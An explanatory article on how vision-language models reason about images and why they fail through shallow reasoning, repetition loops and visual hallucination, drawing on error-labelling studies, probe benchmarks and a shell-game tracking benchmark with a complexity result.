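# How vision-language models fail at visual reasoning: shallow reasoning, repetition and hallucination

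## How a vision-language model reasons about an image

A vision-language model (VLM), or multimodal model, takes images and text as input and writes text. People use these models to read charts and scanned documents, answer questions about photographs, solve geometry problems from a diagram and find the right button on a screen. When a question can't be answered at a glance, many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text is called the chain of thought, or chain for short. The chain can stop too early, repeat itself until it reaches the output length limit, or describe things that the image does not show.

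An invented example shows how these differ. A bar chart gives a shop's umbrella sales for four days: 15 on Monday, 45 on Tuesday, 20 on Wednesday and 30 on Thursday. The question is how much sales fell from the best day to the weakest day after it. To answer correctly, a model must find the tallest bar (Tuesday, 45), find the shortest bar to its right (Wednesday, 20), and subtract to get 25. The second step depends on the first, because Monday's bar is the shortest on the chart but comes before Tuesday. A hop is a step that needs its own piece of visual evidence and produces a result that the next step uses. This question has two hops, followed by a subtraction.

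### From pixels to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a vector, a long list of numbers. An image must therefore be converted into vectors too. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these models, describes the usual method. A vision encoder, a neural network separate from the language model, cuts the image into square patches of, say, 16 by 16 pixels. It turns each patch into a vector, then combines information across the vectors so that each reflects its surroundings as well as its own patch. A small connecting network maps the results into the space the language model uses for words, producing vectors called visual tokens.

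The number of visual tokens varies by model and image size. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, turns an image of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 visual tokens (a grid of 24 by 24), and its successor LLaVA-NeXT uses up to 2,880 for an image twice as wide and high, according to *Spectral Heat Flow for Conservative Token Condensation in Vision-Language Models* (2026). Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, merges each two-by-two block of encoder outputs into one visual token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). In an earlier Alibaba model, each token covers 28 by 28 pixels and an image can take from 4 to 16,384 tokens, according to Qwen's *QVQ-72B-Preview* model card. At that rate, the umbrella chart, drawn at 1,120 by 840 pixels, becomes a grid of 40 by 30, or 1,200 visual tokens.

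This conversion loses information, unlike splitting a sentence into tokens, which is reversible. *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026) describes the vision encoder as a lossy compression channel with a finite capacity. If the encoder blurs the few pixels that separate a chart bar at 45 from one at 44, later reasoning can't recover the difference from the tokens.

### One token at a time

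In the most common design, the visual tokens go at the front of the sequence, the question follows, and the model's own output comes last. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it, and starts again with a sequence that is one token longer. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product with one factor per token, as Vo sets out. For a text of three tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$, with $v$ for the visual tokens, it is

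$$P(a, b, c \mid v) = P(a \mid v) \cdot P(b \mid v, a) \cdot P(c \mid v, a, b).$$

The model cannot delete what it has written. Each sentence, right or wrong, becomes input for everything that follows. If the model writes that Tuesday's bar stands at 54 when it stands at 45, it can write a correction later, but the mistake stays in the sequence.

Attention is the operation through which each new position draws on the earlier ones. The model computes a relevance score for every earlier token, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the tokens' vectors. It does this many times in parallel and in layer after layer. The share of the weight that falls on visual tokens is the visual attention. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Visual Memory*, write it as

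$$\Omega_V(t) = \frac{Z_V}{Z_V + Z_T(t)},$$

where $Z_V$ is the sum of the exponentiated scores of the visual tokens and $Z_T(t)$ is the same sum over the text once it is $t$ tokens long. The first sum has a fixed number of terms. The second gains a term with every token that the model writes.

Suppose every token got the same attention score. With 1,200 visual tokens and a question of 50 tokens, the umbrella chart would get 96 percent of the weight. After a chain of 5,000 tokens, its share would be 19 percent. Real scores are very uneven, and a model can still put heavy weight on the one patch it needs, so this calculation shows only that the image's share tends to shrink as the chain grows. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) and *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) both measured attention to the image and found that it peaks early in the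 chain and then falls.

The model takes in the image once, while the text keeps growing. *From Perception to Cognition*, a survey by Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), calls this single pass a fundamental limitation of most models and links it to forgetting and hallucination. The visual tokens stay in the sequence, and attention can still reach them at the five-thousandth token, so it is a little too strong to say, as the survey does, that the model does not revisit the image while it reasons. But the standard design does not encode the image again. The model cannot zoom in on the gap between two bars unless its developers have given it a tool for that, and every reasoning step has to use the same 1,200 vectors, which the encoder usually produces without access to the question.

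Not every model follows this plan exactly. Vo also describes models that keep the visual tokens out of the text sequence and access them through separate cross-attention layers. The attention weights in those layers cover only visual tokens, so a longer text does not draw attention away from the image there. Newer models also reduce the computation that attention requires. In Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from 2026, only every fourth of the 32 layers uses full attention, according to the model card by Qwen, Alibaba's AI team. The other layers use a mechanism that needs less computation and carries a running summary of what came before. NVIDIA's model card for *Qwen3.8-27B*, a larger model released in August 2026, also lists a hybrid layout. In these models, each new token attends to everything before it only in some layers.

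### Chains of thought and how models learn to write them

A model can answer the umbrella question directly, by writing "25" straight after it. It then has to find both bars and subtract within the computation for a single token. A chain of thought spreads the work out, because each written step becomes input for the next. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Perception to Reasoning*, a survey of such chains in multimodal models, formalise the idea as a product of probabilities, summed over all the chains that the model might write. For a question $Q$, a chain of two steps $s_1$ and $s_2$, and an answer $A$, it comes to

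$$P(A \mid Q) = \sum_{s_1, s_2} P(s_1 \mid Q) \cdot P(s_2 \mid s_1, Q) \cdot P(A \mid s_2).$$

The formula is a simplification, since a real model conditions on the image and all the earlier steps even while it writes the answer. But it does capture the main weakness, which is that each step depends on the one before it and the answer depends on the last step, so an error at any step can carry through to the answer.

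*HopChain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a model had to count the dots on five ladybirds. The model counted one dot too many on three of them, then correctly added its counts of 2, 4, 3, 6 and 7 to get 22. The right answer was 19.

Models learn to write chains in stages. Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text and images. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, they show it example requests with good responses and adjust it to make those responses more likely. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes using about 1.2 million examples for this stage, in two formats. Examples with plain answers produce an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests without special training in long reasoning. Examples with written-out chains provide the starting point for a reasoning-trained model, which Qwen calls a "thinking" model.

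Reinforcement learning with checkable answers usually follows. The model receives an image and a question, and writes a reasoning chain and an answer. A program then compares the answer with the known solution. In the version that Wang and colleagues describe, the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The model writes several responses to the same question, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers that of the rest. If one response in four is right, the average is 0.25, so that response becomes more likely and the other three less likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, no response scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the question. Consistent with this, the Qwen3-VL team discarded questions on which all sixteen trial responses failed, and also those with a success rate above 90 percent.

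A reward of this kind depends only on the final answer. A chain that misreads Tuesday's bar as 50 and Wednesday's as 25 still earns the full reward, because the difference is still 25. Developers can partly compensate through their choice of data. The Qwen3-VL team removed mathematics problems that one of its models could solve without the image, and filtered out example chains with excessive repetition. The team also found that repetition was too rare in general reinforcement learning to be corrected efficiently, so it collected prompts known to trigger repetition and penalised it there.

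### Temperature and the token limit

At each step, the model outputs a list of token probabilities, and the software picks a token from it. Temperature, which is set when the model is run, controls how random this choice is. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If the score for "45" is one point higher than the score for "40", "45" is about 2.7 times as likely as "40" at temperature 1 and about 7.4 times as likely at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always picks the top token, which is called greedy decoding, and the same input should then give the same output each time. For reasoning chains from Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen recommends a temperature of 1.0 on general tasks and 0.6 for precise coding work. Some randomness can also stop a chain from repeating a phrase, although the causes of repetition extend well beyond temperature.

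The token limit is the maximum length of the output. For Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen suggests 32,768 tokens for most questions and 81,920 for very hard mathematics and programming problems. When a chain reaches the limit, generation stops, even in the middle of a sentence. If the model has not given its final answer by then, the question normally counts as wrong on a benchmark.

### Three failures on one chart

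In shallow reasoning, the chain carries out fewer dependent steps than the problem requires. On the umbrella chart, a model might write, "The tallest bar is Tuesday's, at 45, so the answer is 45." Every statement about the image is true, but the chain stops after one of the three steps. A model could write four paragraphs about the axis labels and the colours of the bars and still stop at the same place, so the length of the text is a poor measure of how many dependent steps the model carries out correctly. That number is called reasoning depth.

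In repetition, the chain enters a loop, where the model repeats the same text or steps without making progress. For example, the model reads Tuesday's bar as 45, then checks this by noting that the bar ends halfway between 40 and 50. It checks again by noting that the line for 40 is below the top of the bar and the line for 50 is above it, and concludes 45 again. It continues like this until it reaches the token limit, without getting to Wednesday's bar. Some loops are hard to detect by matching text because the wording can change from one round to the next. A single check is not a loop and may well catch an error. The example exaggerates only slightly. *Keel* (2026) documents small reasoning-trained models that repeatedly count the same people on a stage, or keep going back to which part of a picture a label points to, until they reach the limit.

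A visual hallucination is a statement about an image that the image does not support. Here the chain might start with Tuesday's 45 and then give Friday as the weakest day after it, with 10 umbrellas, for a fall of 35. The steps are in the right order and the subtraction is correct, but the chart has no bar for Friday. A likely source of the extra bar is the language prior, which is what the model would predict from text patterns alone. In text, a list of weekdays that reaches Thursday very often goes on to Friday.

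Read literally, the definition of this last category also covers a misread bar or the extra dots on the ladybirds. But Wang and colleagues class the extra dots as a perception error and keep hallucination as a separate category, so one study's hallucination rate can leave out errors that another study counts.

### An early statement from a developer

Two of the three failures, repetition and hallucination, appeared in a developer's own documentation as early as December 2024. That month Alibaba's Qwen team released QVQ-72B-Preview, an experimental open model that added long chains of reasoning to an existing VLM, Qwen2-VL-72B. The announcement listed four limitations, but shallow reasoning was not among them. It said the model could get stuck in circular logic and produce long responses without reaching a conclusion. It also said the model could gradually lose focus on the image during multi-step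 visual reasoning, which led to hallucinations. The longer chains raised the score on MathVision, a set of competition mathematics problems with images, from 25.9 to 35.9, but the model card reported no significant improvement over Qwen2-VL-72B in basic recognition, such as identifying animals or plants.

Qwen gave no figures for how often either failure occurred, so the list is best read as a developer's description of what its staff had seen. In one of Qwen's own demonstrations, the model reads four values from a table, applies the product rule and gets the correct derivative, −29, within a few lines. It then lists the same four values again, raises the possibility that one of the functions is constant, mentions units and a possible typo, and repeats the calculation before ending with the answer −29. In *Trying out QvQ*, the software developer Willison (2024) asked the model to estimate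 the height of an inflatable dragon in a photograph. The model wrote that it was standing next to the dragon and was about 5 feet 10 inches tall, and used this invented height to estimate that the dragon was 8 or 9 feet tall.

QVQ is now outdated. Qwen3.5-4B, which has about one eighteenth as many parameters, scores 74.6 on MathVision. But loops still occur, at least in small models. In the 2026 model card for Qwen3.5-0.8B, Qwen warns that the model is more prone to "thinking loops" than the larger models in its series and may fail to stop. Qwen advises users to watch the output as it arrives so they can interrupt it.

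## Telling errors of seeing from errors of reasoning

Suppose a model answers the umbrella question with 30 instead of 25. It may have read Tuesday's bar as 50 and correctly subtracted Wednesday's 20. Or it may have read every bar correctly, overlooked the words "after it", and subtracted Monday's 15 from Tuesday's 45. A sharper image might prevent the misreading, but it wouldn't help a model that overlooks part of the question.

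Even when a model answers correctly, it may have misread the image. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2026) found that on questions requiring both perception and reasoning, 29 percent of one leading model's correct answers came with a misreading of the image.

Researchers have two main ways to find out what failed. They can read the reasoning chains behind wrong answers and label the error that caused each failure, or they can test one intermediate step of a problem on its own with a probe question.

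### Labelling failed chains

An annotator compares the model's reasoning chain with the image and the correct answer to find the step that caused the error. For *HopChain*, published in March 2026, Wang and colleagues had annotators do this for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large Alibaba model. It had been trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, without the multi-hop questions that are the paper's main subject. They drew 20 wrong answers at random from each of 24 benchmarks, and the annotators named the main cause of each failure. Perception errors were the largest group and reasoning errors the other large one. The annotators also found knowledge gaps and hallucinations.

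Twenty answers per benchmark are too few for a precise estimate. If ten of them were perception errors, the true share on that benchmark could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. Pooling all 480 answers narrows the range but gives every benchmark the same weight. This model scored 96 percent on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, and 4 percent on ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles. Its rare errors on DocVQA therefore count as much in the breakdown as its far more frequent errors on ZeroBench.

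*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, September 2025) gives the exact share of each error type for a much smaller model, the reasoning-trained Vision-R1-7B. The study used four benchmarks, two focused on mathematics and logic and two on close inspection of images. For each failure, GPT-5 received the image, the question, the correct answer and the model's reasoning chain, and chose one main error type. It attributed 55.23 percent of the failures to perception and 33.05 percent to logic, leaving about 12 percent for missing knowledge and unclear cases. Two months earlier, *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) had reported a perception share of 67.0 percent, though it used different error categories.

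Tian and colleagues had people audit 500 failures, and fewer than 20 contained more than one type of error, which suggests that a single label can usually describe a failed chain. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, describe errors as often coupled, with a visual mistake leading to faulty reasoning later in the chain. The two accounts may differ mainly in how they count errors. A model that misreads a bar in a chart and then subtracts correctly has made one error, even though every later line is wrong.

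The audit supports giving each chain a single label, but it doesn't measure how often GPT-5 picks the label a person would. *Lost in Perception* (2026), a study of physics and geometry problems, did check its automated judge, the older GPT-4V, against human judgements. Agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.74 and 0.84, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough for broad comparisons but less reassuring when two categories are only a few points apart.

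Models can also correct themselves, which makes labelling harder. A model might misread a bar in its second step, fix the reading in its fourth and then fail for some other reason. A labeller who stops at the first wrong step would blame the misreading. For the test set in *VisualPRM* (2025), people with university degrees marked every step as correct, incorrect or neutral. This avoids the problem but takes far more work than choosing one label per chain.

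A perception label also doesn't prove that the model was unable to see the detail. Tian and colleagues also stopped the failed chains at earlier points and asked for an immediate answer. They counted a failure as recoverable if any of these early answers was right. The recoverable share of perception errors is given as 32.35 percent in one passage of the paper but as a majority in the introduction. The two would fit if 32.35 percent were a share of all errors. Either way, the test is lenient, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge. On a question with four options, a model guessing independently at random at five stopping points would be right at least once 76 percent of the time. Some of the recovered cases are probably luck. The others suggest that a model can read the image correctly early on and lose that reading as the chain grows, which Tian and colleagues attribute to "visual forgetting".

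Error shares also have to add up to 100 percent, so a category's share can rise even if the model makes no more errors of that kind. *ThinkWise* (November 2026), a paper on a training method, compared 200 labelled failures per model. With the new method, the share of perception errors fell by 8.4 percentage points and that of calculation errors rose by 8.5. The paper attributes this to the method removing some of the perception failures, which left the remaining errors more concentrated in reasoning and arithmetic. The trained model may therefore be no worse at arithmetic than before.

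*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (October 2026) has the largest count, covering 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models on 522 tasks. On still images, 66 percent of the failures were perception errors, such as misjudging which way an object faces. On videos, 57 percent fell into a category that the paper calls latent, which includes overlooking the decisive cue. Perception and latent causes together made up 94 percent of all failures, leaving at most 6 percent for faulty deduction. But the benchmark tests intuitive visual judgement, so its tasks may require little deduction. On tasks that at least five models got wrong, a median of 80 percent of those models failed for the same reason. An error breakdown therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks and is not a fixed property of a model.

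### Where seeing ends

When models failed at logical puzzles in *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), they had usually perceived the image correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The paper calls these failures visual reasoning errors and puts misperception in a separate category. Visual reasoning errors made up more than 80 percent of the errors when the researchers sorted failed reasoning chains by hand into six categories. The puzzles came from PuzzleVQA, in which the solver has to find a pattern in simple arrangements of numbers, colours and shapes.

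The material partly explains this, since a few large numbers in a simple shape are easier to make out than the dots on a ladybird. The definition may explain the rest. In one of the paper's examples, a hexagon consists of six triangles, five of which contain the numbers 6, 4, 7, 1 and 9. The missing number is 3, because the six numbers form three pairs that each add up to 10: 6 and 4, 7 and 3, 1 and 9. GPT-4o listed all five numbers but paired 6 with 1 and 4 with 9, tried several other patterns, and ended up with 8. Its reasoning chain alone doesn't show whether it failed to see which triangles belong together or saw them and tried the wrong rule.

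Wang and colleagues report a similar case. Three pictures show a blue car entering a parking space, and the question is whether it is trying to leave. The model described the wheels in the middle picture as angling outward and answered yes. The annotators called this a reasoning error because, in their view, the model had perceived the car's positions correctly but misinterpreted them. Another annotator could just as reasonably say that the model misread the picture, since it took a car backing in for one pulling out. Yet the annotators called it a perception error when the same model read an arrow pointing at the highest arc in a diagram as pointing at the middle one.

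Other studies separate perception from reasoning differently. *MMErroR* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to identify the error in a flawed chain, classes misread spatial relations as perception errors. Jin and colleagues class the recognition of similar shapes and visual patterns as visual reasoning. The perception category that Tian and colleagues gave GPT-5 includes hallucinations, which Wang and colleagues count separately. So the 55 percent from one paper and the 80 percent from another don't contradict each other and can't be soundly averaged.

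### Probing a single step

Probe questions avoid some of this because each has its own correct answer, so nobody has to interpret a chain of reasoning. Jin and colleagues built theirs from mathematics problems and logical puzzles. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini the image, question and correct answer for each problem and had it write three visual and three textual probes. A visual probe is a question about an intermediate result that depends on the image, such as whether two figures are similar. A textual probe covers a step that doesn't need the image, such as solving an equation once the values are known. On the umbrella chart, "Which is the shortest bar to the right of the tallest?" would be a visual probe and "What is 45 minus 20?" a textual one.

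GPT-4.1 then filtered out probes that had a wrong or ambiguous answer, belonged in the other category or weren't a necessary step. The researchers checked 400 probes by hand and found that 93.0 percent of the mathematical ones and 88.5 percent of the logical ones were correct.

On average, the models scored about 20 points lower on the visual probes than on the textual ones. In both subjects, scores on the visual probes also tracked scores on the full problems more closely than scores on the textual probes did. Jin and colleagues conclude that visual reasoning is the main bottleneck. The study as a whole covered 14 instruction-tuned and 8 reasoning-trained models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and QVQ-72B-Preview. The study appeared in June 2026, but these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the result may not hold for their successors.

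The 20-point gap is large, but its exact size is uncertain. The hand-checked error rates are broken down by subject, not by type of probe, so we can't tell whether the faulty probes were mostly visual, which would account for part of the gap. The appendix's printed instructions for checking textual probes also require each one to depend on the image, which contradicts the definition of a textual probe. This may be a copying mistake. If GPT-4.1 really used those instructions, some of the "textual" probes needed the image, and the true gap is probably wider.

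The correlation is weaker evidence than the gap. Models that are good at one skill tend to be good at others, so their scores rise together whether or not one skill limits another. If most models scored high on the textual probes, the narrow range of scores would by itself weaken the correlation. The visual probes also combine seeing with reasoning. For example, a model has to compare the sides or angles of two triangles to decide whether they are similar. The two types of probe therefore separate steps that need the image from steps that don't, which isn't quite the same as separating seeing from reasoning.

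*VisRes Bench* (Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues, December 2025) is designed to make the visual step as small as possible. It uses photographs and has three levels. At Level 1, a model chooses the patch that fills a hole in a photograph, or matches a scene that is 50 to 80 percent covered. At Level 2, it completes a three-by-three grid of pictures that follows a rule about one attribute, such as the number of objects in each row. Level 3 combines several attributes. Every question has four options, so guessing gives 25 percent accuracy.

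GPT-5 scored 31.1 percent at Level 1, 49.8 at Level 2 and 34.4 at Level 3. Gemini 2.5 scored 33.3, 62.3 and 33.7. People reached about 90 percent at Level 1. The levels are meant to build on one another, from perception to rules to combinations of rules, but both models did better at Level 2 than at Level 1. A model can evidently count dogs without being able to tell which patch continues a ceiling, so a poor score at Level 1 can't by itself explain the failures at higher levels. Malagurski Törtei and colleagues also marked a response as wrong when the model repeated itself or ran past the limit of 32,000 tokens without concluding, so some of the lost points have nothing to do with seeing or reasoning.

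Their probe is more informative than the levels. They picked a single cell from a grid and asked only for its colour, count or orientation. GPT-5 named the colour correctly 97.6 percent of the time and the count 94.2 percent, but the orientation only 49.6 percent. Its near-chance scores on the orientation grids are therefore probably due in large part to poor perception. But GPT-5 also scored only 51 percent on one type of colour grid, in which two cells in each row share a colour and the third differs. Even if it had to identify the colour in all eight visible cells and all four options, at 97.6 percent each it would get all twelve right about 75 percent of the time (assuming independent errors). The remaining failures must come from errors in working out or applying the rule, or from the greater difficulty of reading a whole grid than a single cell that the question points to.

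A good score on a simple probe doesn't rule out every visual failure either. *FORGE* (April 2026), a benchmark of manufacturing tasks, tested whether models could match letter labels on machine parts to positions in the image. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 98.9 percent when given one image. Four of the five models exceeded 97.6 percent at matching labels to positions, the direction that matters most for the benchmark. The paper concludes that failures on the full tasks come from a lack of engineering judgement rather than from perception. That holds for locating parts, but a model can find part C without noticing that it is the wrong part, and the probe doesn't test for that.

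### Replacing the image with words

If a model fails with the image but succeeds with a written description of it, the problem is probably perception. Malagurski Törtei and colleagues converted their grids and answer options into text such as "3 blue globes". GPT-5's score rose from 49.8 to 85.0 percent at Level 2 and from 34.4 to 66.0 percent at Level 3. They conclude that the limitation lies in turning what is visible into symbols, not in logical inference. That conclusion is too strong for Level 3, where GPT-5 still missed a third of the questions with no image to misread. The older GPT-4.1 scored only 43.6 percent at Level 2 from text. The descriptions also help in a way that has little to do with perception, because they leave out the background and other details of the photographs that might distract from the rule.

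*Lost in Perception* used the same kind of test and found that models given verified captions solved a substantial fraction of the problems they had previously failed, but still failed the rest.

Some failures appear only when a model has to combine perception and reasoning. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) tested models with visual probes and text versions of the same mathematics problems. In some cases, a model passed the visual probes and solved the text version but failed the original problem. These failures do not fit well under either "perception" or "reasoning", because the model has both abilities. Reinforcement learning reduced the failures of perception and of reasoning, but many of the affected problems became failures of this combined kind instead of being solved.

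Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026), in *VRIQ*, had the models write the descriptions themselves. VRIQ is a set of 1,391 puzzles in the style of IQ tests. It first appeared in February 2026, and the results below come from the revised version of October 2026. For 209 of the puzzles, each model first described what it saw and then solved the problem. GPT-5.2 judged whether the description was correct, after a calibration of its judgements. The results, in percent, were:

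| Model | Right answers, all 209 puzzles | Correct descriptions | Right answers where the description was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 26.8 | 12.0 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.7 | 62.2 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 92.3 | 90.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9 | 85.6 | 91.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.0 | 84.7 | 88.1 |

Both small models did much better on the puzzles they had described correctly, so perception clearly limits them. They have other problems too, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B still got about three in ten of those puzzles wrong. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 9 to 12 percent of the puzzles they had described correctly, which suggests that they still make some reasoning errors.

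Surprisingly, a correct description made almost no difference to the success rate for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (the last two rows). One possible reason, which Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues warn about, is that these models work on the puzzle before they write anything visible, so their answers needn't be based on the description. Another is that the judge may have rejected descriptions over details that didn't matter for the solution. Either way, we can't learn much from the test about what caused the strongest models' errors.

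The 209 puzzles are also relatively easy. They leave out the two categories that depend most on spatial imagination, rotating figures and visualising three-dimensional objects. GPT-4o solved 84.7 percent of them, but on the full benchmark it averaged 30.3 percent on abstract puzzles and 54.3 percent on those with natural images. On the full set of abstract puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.9 percent at its high reasoning setting and Claude Opus 5 scored 47.0 percent, while people scored 90.3 percent. Most of these models' errors therefore fall outside the 209 puzzles, the part of the benchmark that could help explain them.

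In a separate test, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave three of the models human-verified descriptions that didn't reveal the rule. On puzzles that ask for the next item in a sequence, LLaVA-1.6 gained 41.7 points, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 28.4, and GPT-4o 3.3.

The newest comparison, *Lost in the Grid* (2026), suggests that the bottleneck moves as models improve. In November 2026 it tested seven models on a grid puzzle in which a bad push can't be undone. It also ran preliminary tests of individual abilities, and it presented boards as text or as images. Four open models couldn't apply the rules reliably even from text. The paper labels the bottleneck of one of them, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, as rule application, but that model also did much worse with images than with text on another preliminary test. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking applied the rules correctly 81.0 percent of the time from text, but it scored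 26.6 points lower in the full game when it had to read the board from an image. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 scored 9.5 points lower with images in one preliminary test but showed no such drop in the full game.

The paper attributes the remaining failures of GPT-6.1 and the other proprietary model to planning, partly because that is the explanation left once a model has passed the tests for rules and perception. The way the games ended also supports this explanation. The two models failed 13 to 19 percent of the levels, and 131 of their 140 failed attempts ended in a deadlock after an irreversible push.

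## Accuracy as the number of visual steps grows

When a problem has several visual steps that depend on each other, as in the grid puzzle, one mistake is often enough to make the answer wrong. A model that is reliable at each step can therefore still often fail the whole problem.

### How errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step of an $n$-step problem right with probability $q$, and errors at different steps are independent. The probability that the whole chain is right is then $q^n$. With $q = 0.95$, that is 77 percent for 5 steps, 60 percent for 10 and 36 percent for 20. Raising $q$ to 0.99 lifts the 20-step figure to 82 percent, so a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly improve accuracy on a long problem.

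Real errors are rarely independent, partly because some images are harder than others. A model that reads half of all images perfectly and gets 90 percent of the steps right on the other half averages 95 percent per step, but it solves 56 percent of 20-step problems instead of the 36 percent that $q^n$ predicts. A model may also detect a contradiction and go back, and a second error sometimes undoes the first. If a model has to follow a ball under one of three cups, and each error puts the ball under one of the two wrong cups at random, 95 percent accuracy per step leads to 47 percent after 20 steps, and accuracy never falls below a third. In all these cases $q^n$ is too pessimistic. It is too optimistic if $q$ drops as the chain gets longer, for instance because the model attends less to the image.

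A question may also need fewer visual steps than it appears to. In *SpatialChain* (2026), a benchmark of questions about where objects are, nine models averaged about 2 points higher on questions that chain several spatial relations than on questions with only one. A fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B scored 84.7 percent on the single-relation questions. If it needed to get every relation right and its errors were independent, chaining two relations would lower its accuracy to about 72 percent, but it scored 84.5 percent. *SpatialChain* concludes that the main difficulty is perceiving each relation, and that combining them adds little. That doesn't fully explain the result, because perceiving two relations should still be harder than perceiving one. Models may be able to answer many of these questions without getting every relation right, or their mistakes may be concentrated on the same difficult images.

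More hops made little difference on *CRIT* (2026), a benchmark that combines images with text, because the extra hops mostly involved text, which models handle well. To find out how the number of visual steps affects accuracy, researchers need a task in which every extra step requires looking at the image again and no shortcut leads to the answer.

### Following a ball under identical cups

In the shell game, someone hides a ball under one of several identical cups, swaps the cups, and asks where the ball is. No single frame after the start shows where it is. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, March 2026) introduces VET-Bench, a set of 100 computer-generated videos based on the game. Half show cups, and half show playing cards, where the viewer has to follow the queen of hearts after it turns face down. Each video has three objects and five swaps and lasts about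 12 seconds.

Liu and Lee designed the videos to be solvable. Between consecutive frames, every object moves less than half the smallest distance between any two objects, so a viewer can track each cup correctly by matching it to the nearest cup in the next frame. Each swap takes two seconds, so even a model that samples one frame per second should receive enough frames to follow it.

Every off-the-shelf model tested, including Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5, scored near chance, which is 33 percent. Models with reasoning did no better than those without. Gemini-3-Pro got 34 percent on the cup videos and 40 percent on the card videos. With only 50 videos of each kind, random guessing will usually score between 20 and 46 percent, so these results are not evidence of skill.

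The responses failed in different ways. Some models only named a cup. Others described the shuffle in general terms, and Kimi-K2.5 wrote that the cups had returned to their original positions, which amounts to skipping the problem. The two Gemini models listed the swaps one by one and correctly updated the ball's position after each, but many of the listed swaps were wrong. Wang and colleagues reported a ladybird count that went wrong in the same way.

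Liu and Lee then varied the number of swaps. With no swaps, most models were nearly perfect, since the opening frames show where the ball is. One swap lowered accuracy substantially, and with more swaps it soon levelled off at chance. This decline is steeper than a modest, constant risk of error per swap would produce. The number of objects only changed the odds of guessing correctly. With two cups, where guessing gives 50 percent, the models did not do significantly better than that.

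Gemini-3-Pro and Gemini-3-Flash were the exceptions in the videos without swaps. They often identified the right cup at the start, then described a long series of swaps that never happened and gave the wrong answer. When Liu and Lee asked where the ball was at the start of the video instead of the end, accuracy was nearly perfect again. Asking about the end seems to have prompted the models to describe a shuffle, which is consistent with a strong language prior, though tests designed to detect invented content would be better evidence for one.

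Earlier scores had hidden this weakness. Gemini-3-Pro scored 80 percent on the 189 cup games in the test set of the Perception Test, an older benchmark of filmed scenes. But in some videos the cups looked different from one another, in some they were transparent, and a few videos ended with somebody lifting the cups. After Liu and Lee removed the videos with such shortcuts, Gemini-3-Pro scored 36 percent on the remaining 107. It scored 31 percent on the 65 videos with exactly three cups and at least one swap.

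### A theorem about depth

Liu and Lee also asked whether a transformer, the type of network behind most VLMs, could in principle solve the game without writing anything down. They studied a yes-or-no version, deciding whether every object is back where it started after the shuffle, and proved that it is NC¹-complete for any fixed number of identical objects, five or more.

NC¹ is a class of problems that a machine can solve in few rounds if it can do many small operations at once in each round. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For example, following a list of 16 swaps one after another takes 16 rounds. But the machine can also merge each pair of neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, handling all eight pairs in one round. Repeating this leaves four rearrangements, then two, then one, so 16 swaps need only four rounds and a thousand need only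 ten.

The first half of the proof uses this method. Because the objects move little between frames, each pair of neighbouring frames gives one unambiguous rearrangement, and merging these rearrangements in pairs gives the result for the whole video.

"Complete" means the problem is also among the hardest in its class. To show this, Liu and Lee start from the problem of deciding whether a list of swaps between neighbours in a row of five items restores the original order, which David Barrington proved NC¹-complete in 1989. They turn each swap into a short clip in which one object passes above its neighbour, and play the clips in sequence. Solving the video problem would also solve the list problem, so the video problem must be at least as hard.

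A transformer has a fixed number of layers. Earlier theoretical work showed that what it computes for one token lies within TC⁰, a class of problems that can be solved in a constant number of rounds of computation, however long the input is. TC⁰ is widely conjectured to be strictly smaller than NC¹. If so, no fixed-depth transformer that answers immediately can solve the game for videos of every length.

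Writing out the steps removes this limit, because each new token gets its own pass through all the layers. If a model writes the position after every swap, the number of passes grows with the number of swaps.

With two objects, the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and that problem is in TC⁰. Shortcuts may also exist for three or four objects, so the theorem doesn't cover the three-object videos on which the models failed.

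### Does depth explain the failures?

The first results from VET-Bench suggest that the models had a more basic problem with seeing which objects moved. Merging five swaps takes three rounds, and even the small Qwen3.5-4B has 32 layers. Accuracy had already dropped after a single swap, when there was nothing to merge.

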